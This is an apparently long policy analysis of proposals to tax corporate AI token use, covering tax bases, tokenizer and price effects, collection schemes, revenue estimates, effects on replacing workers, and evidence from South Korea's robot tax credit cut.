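Rajan does not specify what the tax would be charged on, but his remark about tracking payments to foreign providers suggests a percentage of what firms pay. In *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, Kravcenko lists three other ways to tax AI use: a charge per token, a charge per request to a model, and a share of the revenue that the use generates. Wossnig (2026) reports in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge on token bills, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

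A tax on token bills and a tax on provider revenue are very similar. If a provider sells a bank $100 of tokens, a 3% tax raises $3 either way. But a revenue tax would normally include what providers earn from consumers and from customers abroad, whereas Rajan wants to tax corporate use. A revenue tax would also include subscriptions, which many firms buy for a flat monthly fee per employee, with no token bill. A corporate token tax would have to cover those subscriptions too, or firms would switch to them.

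Governments could also tax the computing itself, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) accept that operations may be easier to audit but prefer to tax tokens. They imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its developer halves the operations needed to produce those tokens, a tax on operations also halves, even though the model displaces just as much human work.

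Tokens have the same weakness. On OpenAI's internal test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A fixed tax per output token would therefore have raised 22% less. A percentage tax on their price would have raised about 38% less, because OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%.

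A tax on operations could also cover training new models. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that such a tax discourages the training that improves models. Rajan's tax would apply only to models in use.

### Why a fixed sum would be uneven

Every language model uses a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens before the model reads it. One tokenizer may treat "retraining" as a single token, while another splits it into "re" and "training". If the tax were a fixed sum per token, customers of a model with the second tokenizer would pay twice as much tax on that word.

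Token counts for whole documents can also differ widely. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in June, has a new tokenizer that the company says produces about 30% more tokens from the same text than Sonnet 4.6's. In *What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through both tokenizers, and the count rose 42%, from 2,356 tokens to 3,341. Under a tax of $1 per million tokens, a firm that processed a million documents of that length would owe $2,356 with Sonnet 4.6 and $3,341 with Sonnet 5. Because Anthropic kept its standard price per token, a percentage tax would also rise by 42%, but so would the firm's bill.

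The tax would also depend on language. On Sonnet 4.6, the Mandarin text of the declaration needs 42% more tokens than the English text. On Sonnet 5, it needs less than 1% more, but the Spanish text still needs 42% more. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Chinese takes 11% to 64% more tokens than English on Claude and GPT models but fewer on the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. A government could set a separate rate for each language, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, but it would have to revise the rates whenever a provider changed its tokenizer.

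Providers also control how many tokens are counted. Suppose one redesigned its tokenizer to produce half as many tokens for the same work and doubled its price per token. Its customers' bills before tax would stay the same, but a fixed tax per token would raise half as much. Irwin and colleagues don't worry much about this, because they expect a token tax to encourage tokenizers that save energy, but the government would still lose the revenue.

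Prices vary even more than token counts. Providers charge less for input, the text a model reads, than for output, the text it writes. They also discount cached input, which the model has already processed for an earlier request. The table applies a fixed tax and a percentage tax to two OpenAI models. The Astra prices come from OpenAI's November announcement, and the prices for GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, come from Asianet Newsable's September article *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Sol And Luna, Slashing API Prices 50%*.

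| Type of token | Price per million | Tax of $1 per million, as a share of the price | Tax of 10%, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, input | $0.10 | 1,000% | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Luna, output | $0.50 | 200% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input | $0.40 | 250% | $0.04 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, new input | $8.00 | 12.5% | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, output | $40.00 | 2.5% | $4.00 |

The fixed tax would do the opposite of what Rajan wants by pushing firms from Luna towards Astra, which is probably better able to do the work of skilled employees.

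A proposed fixed sum can also easily be far too high. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes a plan by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, as a fee of "a fraction of a cent per token". A tenth of a cent per token is $1,000 per million tokens, or 25 times what OpenAI charges for Astra's output. McMorrow presumably means a much smaller fraction.

Many models also produce reasoning tokens, the intermediate steps they write before answering. Providers generally bill these as output, even when customers can't see them. Two firms could ask the same question, get the same answer and owe different amounts of tax because one had chosen a higher reasoning setting. Speed changes the price of tokens but not their number, so a fixed tax per token would be the same at any speed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists half the standard rate for work that can wait and double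 the standard rate for the fast mode.

### What happens when prices change

OpenAI cut the price of its mid-range model from $4 to $2 per million input tokens in September, when it replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens would have risen from 25% of the price to 50% without any decision by the government. A 10% tax would have fallen from 40 cents to 20 cents per million tokens, and firms would have had to buy twice as many tokens for the government to collect the same amount.

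According to Wossnig, Dave Friedman, a critic of Cuban's plan, argues that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed tax per token that began at 10% of the price would equal 2,000% of it a year later. Friedman's figure probably compares models of equal ability, because list prices for the best models fall much more slowly. Prices can also rise. AI computing from China's main cloud companies rose about 30% in price during 2026, according to AFPBB News' *トークン経済が新たな成長分野に* (2026) ("The token economy becomes a new growth field").

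A government could keep revising a fixed sum to match the market. A percentage would do this automatically.

### How Irwin, Wu and Barez would collect the tax

Irwin and colleagues propose that AI companies pay a percentage tax on what they bill customers for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe the government 10 cents on a $1 bill. Companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing. Sales to businesses would also be exempt, so the tax would not cover the corporate use that Rajan wants to tax, but a government could collect a tax on that use in the same way.

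The scheme relies on cloud providers, the companies whose data centres run the models. They already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. Irwin and colleagues want the law to require them to record and check token use as well, and to report the tax due.

The cloud provider would first compare the AI company's reported token count with its own records, without looking inside the model. An AI company can defeat this check by choosing among several valid ways to split the same text into tokens, running a cheaper model than the one it sold, or misstating the number of hidden reasoning tokens. Irwin and colleagues hope researchers can develop watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output, to verify the count. They also suggest using sealed areas of a chip that can certify what has run there.

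If the cloud provider can't verify the token count, it works out which model ran and charges a standard amount for an average request. The idea comes from Norway, which taxes oil companies on official standard prices. The standard charge limits what an AI company can gain by under-reporting, but it could be too high for a company whose customers ask short questions and too low for one whose customers run long jobs.

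If standard rates also fail, outside auditors inspect the AI company's system, and the company must by law show them how it generates its output. Irwin and colleagues want this only as a last resort because it raises intellectual-property concerns. But they also write that the outside checks and the standard rates are unsolved problems, so for now every audit would need inside access. That is hard to reconcile with the high auditability score they give a token tax when they compare it with other taxes.

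The scheme also works best when the cloud provider is independent of the AI company, but some companies are both. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would impose the same duties on a company that does both, which would then be checking its own figures.

A percentage tax on corporate use would need far fewer of these checks. If a bank spends $1 million on tokens, the tax authority can compare the bank's accounts with the provider's. A provider that declares only $500,000 of that risks discovery, because the bank will deduct the full $1 million from its taxable profit. Irwin and colleagues need stronger checks partly because their tax would fall on consumers, who don't file accounts.

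Shanghai already bases a subsidy on firms' AI bills. In its 2026 call for applications, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization offers "token vouchers" towards the fees that local firms pay to use other companies' models. If a firm uses a model through a cloud platform, the platform must be unrelated to the firm. The same rule would make sense for a tax, since related companies can agree on an artificial price. However, firms have more reason to show their invoices when claiming a subsidy than when paying a tax.

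### Would China's token standards help?

In March 2026 China adopted "ciyuan" as the official Chinese word for a token, but in June AFPBB News reported that the country still had no uniform standard for measuring, pricing or settling tokens. WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026) was therefore premature in saying that the adoption gave the country's AI services a standard unit, much like the kilowatt-hour for electricity. Draft national standards define the term, according to Xinhua's *China solicits public opinions on 22 national standards for data sector* (2026), but a definition does not specify how providers should split a sentence into tokens. The National Data Administration now plans to improve the standards for measurement and billing, according to NDTV Profit's *China Plans To Strengthen AI Token Standards In Computing Push*.

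If the tax were a fixed sum per token, a standard tokenizer would help, because officials could run any visible text through it and get the same count for every provider. But they couldn't recount reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, and a weak model's tokens would still be taxed the same as a strong model's. A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station supplies it, but Wei Kai, who heads AI research at a Chinese state institute, has said that the intelligence in tokens from different models varies widely, according to Huanqiu's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026) ("First national platform for monitoring token services launched"). A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem because customers already pay more for better tokens.

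### Buying AI from abroad

Rajan is probably right that governments can tax foreign providers, at least on what they sell to firms. Value-added tax (VAT), the sales tax that most countries outside the United States use, already covers these sales. When a German firm buys software from an American company, the firm declares German VAT on its own return (the "reverse charge"). When a German consumer buys it, the American company has to register and pay the tax.

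A token tax could use the reverse charge too, but firms would have more reason to cheat. The German firm gains nothing by hiding the purchase because it can normally reclaim the VAT on the same return, whereas a token tax would cost it money. Still, leaving the purchase out of its accounts would usually cost a firm more than paying the tax. If the token tax were set at the employer's payroll-tax rate, a US firm that omitted a $100 AI invoice would save $7.65 but lose a deduction worth $21. It would do better to keep the deduction and label the purchase as something else, such as consulting. Distinguishing AI from other services may therefore be harder than tracking the payments, the difficulty Rajan mentions.

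Digital services taxes make the seller responsible for paying. In 2020 Britain introduced a 2% tax on what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, wherever the company is based. Under India's tax on online advertising, which ran from 2016 to 2025, Indian firms that bought ads withheld 6% of what they paid foreign companies and passed it to the government.

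Such taxes can cause trade disputes because many of the companies affected are American. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept them, and suggest that groups of countries adopt a token tax together. A token tax would be easier to defend if it applied the same rate to domestic and foreign AI, although in most countries it would still fall mainly on American and Chinese providers.

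Some opponents, including the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, argue that a token tax would make foreign models more attractive. It would if it applied only to domestic providers, but a tax on every token purchase by an American firm would charge the same rate for Chinese and American models.

In Wossnig's simulated economy, token taxes largely miss the profits that foreign owners make from AI, while a digital services tax or a withholding tax captures them. He assumes that these profits amount to about an eighth of national output. The result matters for a country like Britain, which imports much of its AI and may want a share of the profits, but it matters less for Rajan's purpose, which is to change what the customer pays. A token tax that customers withheld from payments abroad would also closely resemble the taxes Wossnig finds effective.

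### Models that firms run themselves

A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own chips pays for hardware, electricity and engineers, but gets no bill for tokens. Suppose it could run the model itself for $105,000 a year or buy the same service for $100,000. A 7.65% tax would raise the cost of buying to $107,650, making it cheaper for the firm to run the model itself. It could still replace just as many people with AI, but the government would collect no token tax. The AI Daily Brief expects large firms to run their own models, which smaller competitors may be unable to afford.

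Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest keeping an international register of advanced chips and building monitoring devices into the hardware, but both still need research. They do not estimate how many firms run their own models.

The popularity of open-weight models is a poor guide to how much AI use would escape the tax, because a firm that uses one through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, still gets a bill that a government could tax. Many Chinese models are open-weight, and AFPBB News reported that Chinese companies made two of the three most-used models on OpenRouter in one week of May 2026. Shanghai's vouchers also cover firms that install another company's model privately, so the city evidently expects some to do so, but this doesn't show how much AI use would go untaxed.

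Taxing computing as well as tokens would close part of the gap. Kravcenko reports that the US congressman Greg Casar has proposed doing both. A firm that rents AI chips gets a bill for them even if it gets none for tokens, and a government could tax purchased chips at the time of sale. But the same chips also run weather forecasts and engineering simulations, so the government would have to exempt those uses or apply a tax that wasn't meant for them.

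### AI inside other products and services

Many firms get AI as part of software they already use. An office program may include a writing assistant at no extra charge, and a customer-service company may bill for each complaint it resolves. If the software company buys its tokens from a provider, the government can tax that purchase, and the software company will probably pass at least some of the tax on to its customers. If the government also taxed the customer's subscription, it would tax the same tokens twice.

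When a company makes both the model and the software, as when Google's model drafts an email in Google's office software, no one buys the tokens. The tax authority would have to assign them a price, so the standard rates of Irwin and colleagues would be useful even for a percentage tax. Foreign software is similarly difficult to tax, because its maker may have bought the tokens in another country.

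Deciding what counts as AI can also be hard. Faivre and Cen ask whether a tax on AI's electricity use should include the power behind a search engine, whose results can indirectly produce training data for AI models. A token tax avoids that question, but officials would still have to decide how much of a $30 monthly software subscription is for AI.

Firms can also import finished work. If an American insurer hires a company in Manila to handle its claims, and that company uses AI, the insurer's invoice will be for claims handling and won't list any tokens. Irwin and colleagues argue that companies couldn't avoid a token tax by moving their computing to a low-tax country, because the tax depends on where the customer is. That rule covers offshore data centres, but a multinational can also make a foreign subsidiary the customer. To tax the AI used in the imported service, the government would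 have to estimate how much the subsidiary had used.

A country that exports services would have the opposite problem. If India taxed the tokens its outsourcing companies buy, those companies would be at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. VAT systems deal with this by refunding the tax on exports. A token tax could do the same, but it would raise less revenue.

### How much would it raise?

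A 3% tax on all the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $3.5 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a securities filing, or $68 billion annualized, which brings the total to about $118 billion. At 7.65% the tax would raise about $9 billion, and at Weinberg's 10% about $12 billion.

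A 3% tax would raise $3.5 billion, about 0.2% of the $1.7 trillion that US payroll taxes bring in each year. That would be enough to cut the payroll-tax rate by roughly 0.03 percentage points.

The $118 billion is a rough stand-in for what Rajan wants to tax. It includes consumer subscriptions and sales to customers outside the United States, and it omits Google, Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese provider. The calculation also assumes the tax would not lead firms to use less AI or run their own models. But even if the true base were five times as large, a 3% tax would raise only about $18 billion, or 1% of payroll tax revenue.

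Revenue from a fixed sum per token would be harder to predict. China's daily token use had passed 500 trillion by June, according to WAM. A tax of $1 per million tokens would in theory bring in more than $180 billion a year from that use, well above the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But AFPBB News reports that a Chinese telecoms company sells tokens to one-person businesses in Shanghai for as little as 1 yuan per million, or about 14 US cents. The tax would raise that price about eightfold, and many of those businesses would stop buying.

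The size of the token tax would also limit Rajan's training credit. If firms could use the credit only against that tax, as he suggests, they could never claim more in total than they owed. A limit of $3.5 billion a year comes to about $22 for each of roughly 160 million US employees.

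## Would the tax change a firm's decision to replace a worker?

A token tax of 10% or less would rarely save the job of a worker AI can fully replace, because the tokens would probably cost far less than the worker's pay. It would have more effect on uses of AI that barely cover their cost, many of which help employees do their jobs. Rajan's other way of making AI more expensive, building fewer data centres, has the same weakness and is harder to control. South Korean firms bought far fewer robots after the government cut a tax credit for buying them, but there is little evidence that the firms hired more people instead.

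### An illustrative $60,000 job

Suppose a firm pays an employee $60,000 a year. The employer's payroll tax of 7.65% adds $4,590, so she costs the firm $64,590. If AI can do all of her work for $6,000 of tokens, replacing her saves $58,590 a year. A 10% token tax adds $600 to the AI bill, and the firm still saves $57,990.

The tax changes the firm's decision only if it is larger than the saving. The table shows how this depends on the token bill.

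| Yearly token bill | Saving before any token tax | Cost of a 10% tax | Raised by a 7.65% tax | Rate that would raise $4,590 | Rate that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,000 | $58,590 | $600 | $459 | 76.5% | 976.5% |
| $30,000 | $34,590 | $3,000 | $2,295 | 15.3% | 115.3% |
| $60,000 | $4,590 | $6,000 | $4,590 | 7.65% | 7.65% |

A 10% tax would make the firm keep its employee only if the tokens already cost more than about $58,700.

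The example leaves out several costs. Health insurance and office space make an employee more expensive than her salary suggests, while a firm that uses AI has to set it up, check its work and deal with its mistakes. These costs could make the two options much closer in total cost, but the token tax wouldn't apply to them. A 10% tax on $6,000 of tokens would still be $600, so it would change the decision only for a firm that expected to save less than $600 by replacing the worker.

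The same calculation applies when a firm is choosing between hiring a graduate and using AI, except that it would owe no severance pay if it chose AI.

### Equal rates or equal money?

By saying a token tax could "level the playing field", Rajan could mean taxing AI and wages at the same rate, or collecting as much money from the AI as the government did from the worker. In the example, a tax at the payroll rate of 7.65% raises $459, a tenth of the $4,590 that the government loses when the firm stops paying the employee. The government would need a rate of 76.5% to recover the full $4,590, or 15.3% if the token bill were $30,000.

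If the employee doesn't find another job, the government loses more than $4,590, because it also loses her half of the payroll tax and her income tax. But the firm's taxable profit rises by $58,590, which could bring in about $12,300 in corporate tax at the 21% rate. The government would collect less if competition forced the firm to pass its saving on to customers, and the corporate tax revenue would not go to Social Security.

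Under either meaning of a level field, whether both options carry a 7.65% tax or both carry a tax of $4,590, the firm chooses whichever is cheaper before tax. It therefore replaces the employee when AI costs less than $60,000, whereas without a token tax it would do so when AI costs less than $64,590. Levelling the field changes the decision only when the cost of AI falls between those two figures, which is the case Rajan objects to, in which a firm automates to save tax. The range is narrower if, as most economists believe, employees pay for much of the payroll tax through lower wages.

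The difference matters because, in practice, a government would have to set one rate for everyone. At 76.5%, the firm would keep its employee whenever the tokens cost more than about $36,600, even if AI was up to $23,400 cheaper before tax. It would also pay 76.5% on the tokens its remaining employees use, although the government has lost no payroll tax on those employees. Equal rates therefore suit Rajan's August proposal better, but they would do little to discourage profitable layoffs, which was his aim in November.

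### What firms spent on AI in 2026

Most firms spend much less on AI than the example assumes. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked US executives in March what their firms would spend on AI that year. The average was $2,068 per employee, up from $1,358 in 2025. A few heavy spenders pull up the average, and more than half of firms expected to spend $200 or less. The question covered hardware, staff training and IT support as well as software and subscriptions, so a token tax would apply to only part of this money.

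Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, has more direct data. According to TechInformed, its figures cover AI subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented AI computing. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* puts median AI spending in July at $11.95 per employee, and spending by the top tenth of firms at about $650. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives an August figure of $7,205 for the top 1%. All of these figures are monthly. The table multiplies them by twelve and applies a 10% tax to the whole amount, which overstates what a firm would owe on tokens alone.

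| Firms | AI spending per employee, per year | 10% tax |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' survey, typical firm | $200 or less | $20 or less |
| Executives' survey, average | $2,068 | $207 |
| Executives' survey, professional and business services | $3,470 | $347 |
| Ramp, median firm | $143 | $14 |
| Ramp, top 10% | $7,800 | $780 |
| Ramp, top 1% | $86,460 | $8,646 |

Even Ramp's median may be too high for the country as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, considers Ramp's customers far more technologically advanced than other businesses.

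These figures are averages over everyone on the payroll, so they don't show what it costs to replace one person. If a firm with 100 employees replaced one of them with $6,000 of tokens, its spending would rise by only about $60 per remaining employee. Average spending can therefore be low even when replacing a worker is cheap.

The tax would be a serious expense for the top 1% of firms. At 10%, they would owe $8,646 per employee, almost twice the employer's payroll tax on a $60,000 salary. Their staff must be very well paid, since Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes even this group's AI budgets as a fraction of payroll. Fortune (2026) reports that the top 1% also provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. A percentage tax would therefore raise most of its money from a few firms, many of them probably technology companies, and almost nothing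 from the typical employer.

### How firms respond to token prices

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run elasticity for AI models is just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% tax that providers passed on in full would reduce token use by about 10%.

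The response to a tax would probably be smaller than the economists estimated. They compared companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices, so their estimate includes customers who switched to a cheaper seller. Switching wouldn't help customers avoid the tax if every seller charged it.

A large discount raises the same problem. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI sold two new models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price through the marketplace OpenRouter. It also cut their list prices on 30 July, so for most of the period Terra cost 60% less than before the discount and Luna 90% less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. But about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other AI companies. Both models had also been on sale for less than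 three weeks when the discount began, so their use would probably have grown anyway.

The end of the discount is a better guide to a tax's effect because it raised the price. The price doubled on 15 August, but over the next six days customers used 1.38 times as many Terra and Luna tokens per day as during the discount. Six days is a very short period, and the models were still gaining users. However, the doubling did not visibly reduce use, and it was ten times the increase that a 10% tax would cause.

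Ordinary changes in token prices would often hide the tax's effect on what a firm pays. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) records OpenAI's list-price cuts of 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Prices also rise, and Willison reported that Google had scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens. A firm that paid $6,000 in March for the work in the example would have paid about $3,550 in September, or about $3,900 with a 10% tax.

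Part of that 41% probably comes from firms switching to cheaper models. Ramp has heard from businesses that now set a cheaper model as the company-wide default, and the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. So besides paying the tax or keeping the employee, a firm could move some of the work to a cheaper model and end up with a lower bill than before the tax.

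### Why uses that help employees may go first

A firm that faces a new tax on AI will first drop the uses that were barely worth their cost. Suppose an employee uses $1,000 of tokens a year for research that her manager thinks is worth $1,050 to the firm. A 10% tax raises the cost to $1,100, so the manager cancels the research. But the firm keeps using $6,000 of tokens to do a former colleague's job, because that still saves almost $58,000.

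The savings from replacing a worker with AI are also easier to see than the benefits of giving a worker AI. A salary the firm no longer pays shows up in its accounts, but the finance department may be unable to measure any saving when an employee uses AI to finish a report an hour earlier. If a budget cut takes away her AI assistant, she gets less done, which weakens the case for keeping her.

The executives' survey suggests that most AI spending is for purposes other than cutting staff, or at least that firms don't expect staff cuts to pay for it. Barrero and colleagues found that firms expected AI to reduce their need for graduates by 0.8% over the next year, and for other workers by 1.1%. If each worker cost as much as the employee in the example, a 1% reduction would save about $650 per employee, less than a third of the average AI budget. The comparison is rough, because savings on wages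 continue after the first year and a few firms account for much of the spending. But if it is roughly right, most of a token tax would fall on AI that firms didn't buy to cut staff.

There are exceptions. Some AI assistants are so useful that no firm would cancel them over a 10% tax. Some replacements barely save money, such as an AI agent that uses an enormous number of tokens to do a low-paid clerk's work, and a token tax could save the clerk's job. The tax can't target such cases, though, because a provider's invoice doesn't show whether the tokens helped an employee or replaced one. A higher rate would save more of these jobs, but it would also lead firms to cancel more of the research that employees do with AI.

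### Fewer data centres as a substitute for a tax

Like a tax, the slowdown in data-centre building that Rajan welcomed in November would make AI more expensive and so discourage firms from replacing workers. If computing capacity grows more slowly than demand, providers can charge more.

A $600 increase in its bill would affect the firm in the example the same way whether it came from a tax or a shortage. But tax revenue goes to the government, which could spend it on retraining, while the extra money from a shortage goes to the companies that already own data centres, chips and AI models. The government would collect only the ordinary tax on their additional profits, and a country that imports its AI services might not get even that. A pause on new data centres would also protect existing owners from new competitors, bringing the world closer to the future Rajan feared in March, in which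 a few dominant platforms charge high prices.

A government can set a tax at 10%, but it can't choose how much a pause raises prices, because that depends on the same hard-to-measure elasticity. Suppose a pause leaves customers with 10% less computing than they would otherwise have had. To reduce demand to match, the price would have to rise by about 5% if the elasticity is two, 11% if it is one, and 23% if it is one half. Even the largest increase would add only about $1,400 to the token bill of the firm in the example, which wouldn't be enough to make it keep its employee.

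AI companies could also reduce the shortage. Rajan expects investors to respond to a slowdown by limiting the computing used to develop new models. If the companies used that capacity to serve customers, the supply of tokens would fall less, so the price would rise less. Engineers may also find ways to produce more tokens from the same chips.

Token prices followed capacity only loosely in the summer of 2026. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who said in July that the company would spend $220 billion that year and still be unable to meet demand. Yet the price per token that Ramp's customers paid was falling at the time.

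The pause that US politicians are demanding would also be slow to affect prices, because it concerns new approvals and a data centre approved today takes time to build. The effect would be hard to reverse quickly if prices rose too far. The pause would also raise prices for consumers, universities and foreign firms, whereas Rajan wants to tax only companies' use.

One advantage of a slowdown over a tax is that nobody has to define a token, audit a provider or decide what counts as AI. It would also affect firms that run open-weight models themselves, because their chips need data centres too. Rajan has other reasons for wanting a slowdown that don't depend on its effect on prices, including giving regulators more time.

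### What happened when South Korea cut its robot subsidy

No country has taxed AI tokens for long enough to study the effect on jobs, so the closest evidence concerns machines. South Korea introduced a tax credit for automated equipment, including industrial robots, in 2002. In 2018 a new government that wanted to help small firms compete with large ones cut the credit from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms, and from 3% to 1% for large firms. Small firms kept their 7%. Newspapers called the cut a robot tax, although the government was still subsidising robots. The cut made a $100,000 robot $2,000 more expensive for medium-sized and large firms.

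In *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues used the reform as a natural experiment. They compared robot installations in the same industries in Korea and Japan from 2014 to 2021, and found that Korean installations fell by 28% relative to Japanese ones.

Accounts of the study differ on employment and the size of the cut. According to the abstract, affected firms increased employment. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank that criticises robot taxes, reports no significant effect on average and describes the reform as a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms. The full study, included in Braun's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), also finds no significant average effect on employment, but it shows that 7% was the rate for small firms and that this rate did not change.

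The economists compared employment at affected Korean firms with employment at similar small firms that kept the full credit. Across all affected firms, employment rose by about 2%, too little to distinguish from no change. They then split the firms by how easily they could raise money, judged by size and age. Employment rose by about 4% in the better-financed half, the only group for which the abstract's claim is true, and that result barely passes the usual test of statistical significance. These firms' total spending on staff did not rise significantly, so they probably hired mostly lower-paid workers.

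Even the difference between the two groups is uncertain. Firms in the other half had an estimated increase of 2%, and both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be the same. Braun also cites a separate working paper by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by 3.8% at firms with revenue of 50 to 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell. Some firms may therefore have replaced robots with people, but neither study shows a general increase in jobs.

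The fall in robot installations is better established, but its size is uncertain. The study's introduction gives 28%, while its detailed results give 30.2%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 50%. The same government also reduced the credit for safety equipment by two percentage points and cut research credits for large firms, which may have contributed to the fall. The comparison with Japan can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the change to the robot credit. Within Korea, however, installations fell more in industries with a larger share of affected firms.

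A fall of 30% looks surprisingly large, since the reform raised the after-tax cost of a robot by only about 2.6% under the study's assumptions about depreciation and interest rates. Part of the explanation may be that installations measure additions to the robots a firm already has. If a factory with 100 robots normally replaces ten a year, but higher costs lead it to make do with 97, it buys seven that year. Its purchases fall by 30%, although it has only 3% fewer robots. This effect can't fully explain the fall in Korea, which lasted several years, but it is a reason not to read the 30% as the share of automation that a small tax would prevent.

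After the reform, firms that found it hard to raise money reduced their total investment by about 5% of their assets relative to similar small firms, with no gain in employment. Better-financed firms didn't reduce investment, and their sales rose by about 6%. The economists conclude that the old credit had encouraged these firms to buy robots that weren't worth the money. They favour a tax system that treats all technologies alike and see little need for a robot tax at present.

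That conclusion fits the half of Rajan's argument that calls on governments to reduce tax advantages for machines, as South Korea did. A high token tax would go further by adding a tax on top of a neutral system.

### When cheaper machines came with more jobs

Japan made robots cheaper with a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found in *Robots on Sale* that firms eligible for the credit adopted more robots. Firms that adopted robots did not reduce their workforce, and one to three years later they employed more people and sold more.

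This could be the Jevons effect, with lower costs bringing in enough orders that the firms need more people. But growing firms are also more likely to buy robots. The jobs finding comes from following firms before and after they adopted robots, so it is weaker evidence about the tax credit than the adoption finding. The firms may also have taken the extra orders from competitors, whose employees would not appear in these figures.

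The American evidence on faster depreciation that Zwick cited supports the same conclusion, since employment did not fall in the areas where firms bought more equipment. Zwick and James Mahon, in research that Braun mentions, estimated that when firms could immediately deduct an additional 20 percentage points of the cost of eligible equipment, they increased their investment in it by 10% to 17%. So US firms, like Korean ones, respond strongly to the tax treatment of machines.

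The Korean and American results conflict less than they seem to, because more expensive robots affect employment in two ways. They push a firm to use people for some tasks, which adds jobs, but they also raise its costs and limit its sales, which removes jobs. In South Korea these effects may have roughly cancelled out, except perhaps at firms with enough money to reorganise. A technology subsidy can also change what a firm makes. In a Finnish study that Braun mentions, subsidised firms used new machines to make new products rather than to replace workers on existing ones.

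### From robots to AI services

A firm buys a robot in a single purchase of $20,000 to $400,000, depending on the robot's size and function, and then has a strong reason to keep using it. It can postpone the purchase when a tax credit shrinks. A firm pays for AI tokens monthly, so it can try AI cheaply and stop at any time. It would pay a token tax for as long as AI did the work, and a government could raise the tax after the firm had replaced a worker. But the worker would already be gone, and rehiring would cost the firm money.

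Robots are also used in different workplaces, mostly electronics and car factories, while language models mainly affect offices and call centres. The two technologies may therefore affect employment differently even within one country. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports a study by the Bank of Korea's research institute, which found that Korean firms with robots employed about 2% fewer people than firms without them, while firms that adopted AI increased employment. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because AI adopters may have been growing for other reasons, as in the surveys from other countries.

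The most important difference is how much a firm gains by automating. A change of two percentage points could affect so many robot purchases in South Korea only if many of the robots were barely worth buying, and the better-financed firms' later growth in sales suggests that some were not worth buying at all. A token tax would have a similar effect on AI that costs nearly as much as the employee it replaces. It would have almost no effect on the $6,000 system in the example, and if tokens keep getting cheaper, AI will cost far less than an employee in more of the jobs it can do.

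## Should governments tax AI that businesses use?

According to a standard result in tax theory, governments should tax what households buy, not what firms buy from one another. Rajan's tax on corporate AI use would violate that rule. But the result holds only under strict conditions, which automation can break in several ways. Most models of these cases support a small, often temporary tax on business use. One recent model supports a tax larger than the price of the AI, but that figure depends on an unlikely assumption about where people spend their money.

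### Why economists usually spare business inputs

In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees asked how a government should raise money when every tax it can use changes people's behaviour. They proved that, under certain conditions, it should tax what households buy and earn but not business inputs, the things a firm buys to produce what it sells. The economy then produces as much as it can with its workers and machines, which economists call production efficiency.

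Suppose an insurer can settle a batch of claims with $100 of AI or $105 of conventional software. Without a tax, it uses the AI. A 10% tax on business AI raises that cost to $110, so the insurer switches to the conventional software. The government collects nothing, and the same work now uses $5 more of the economy's resources. A tax on insurance policies instead would have raised some money, and the insurer would have kept using the cheaper AI.

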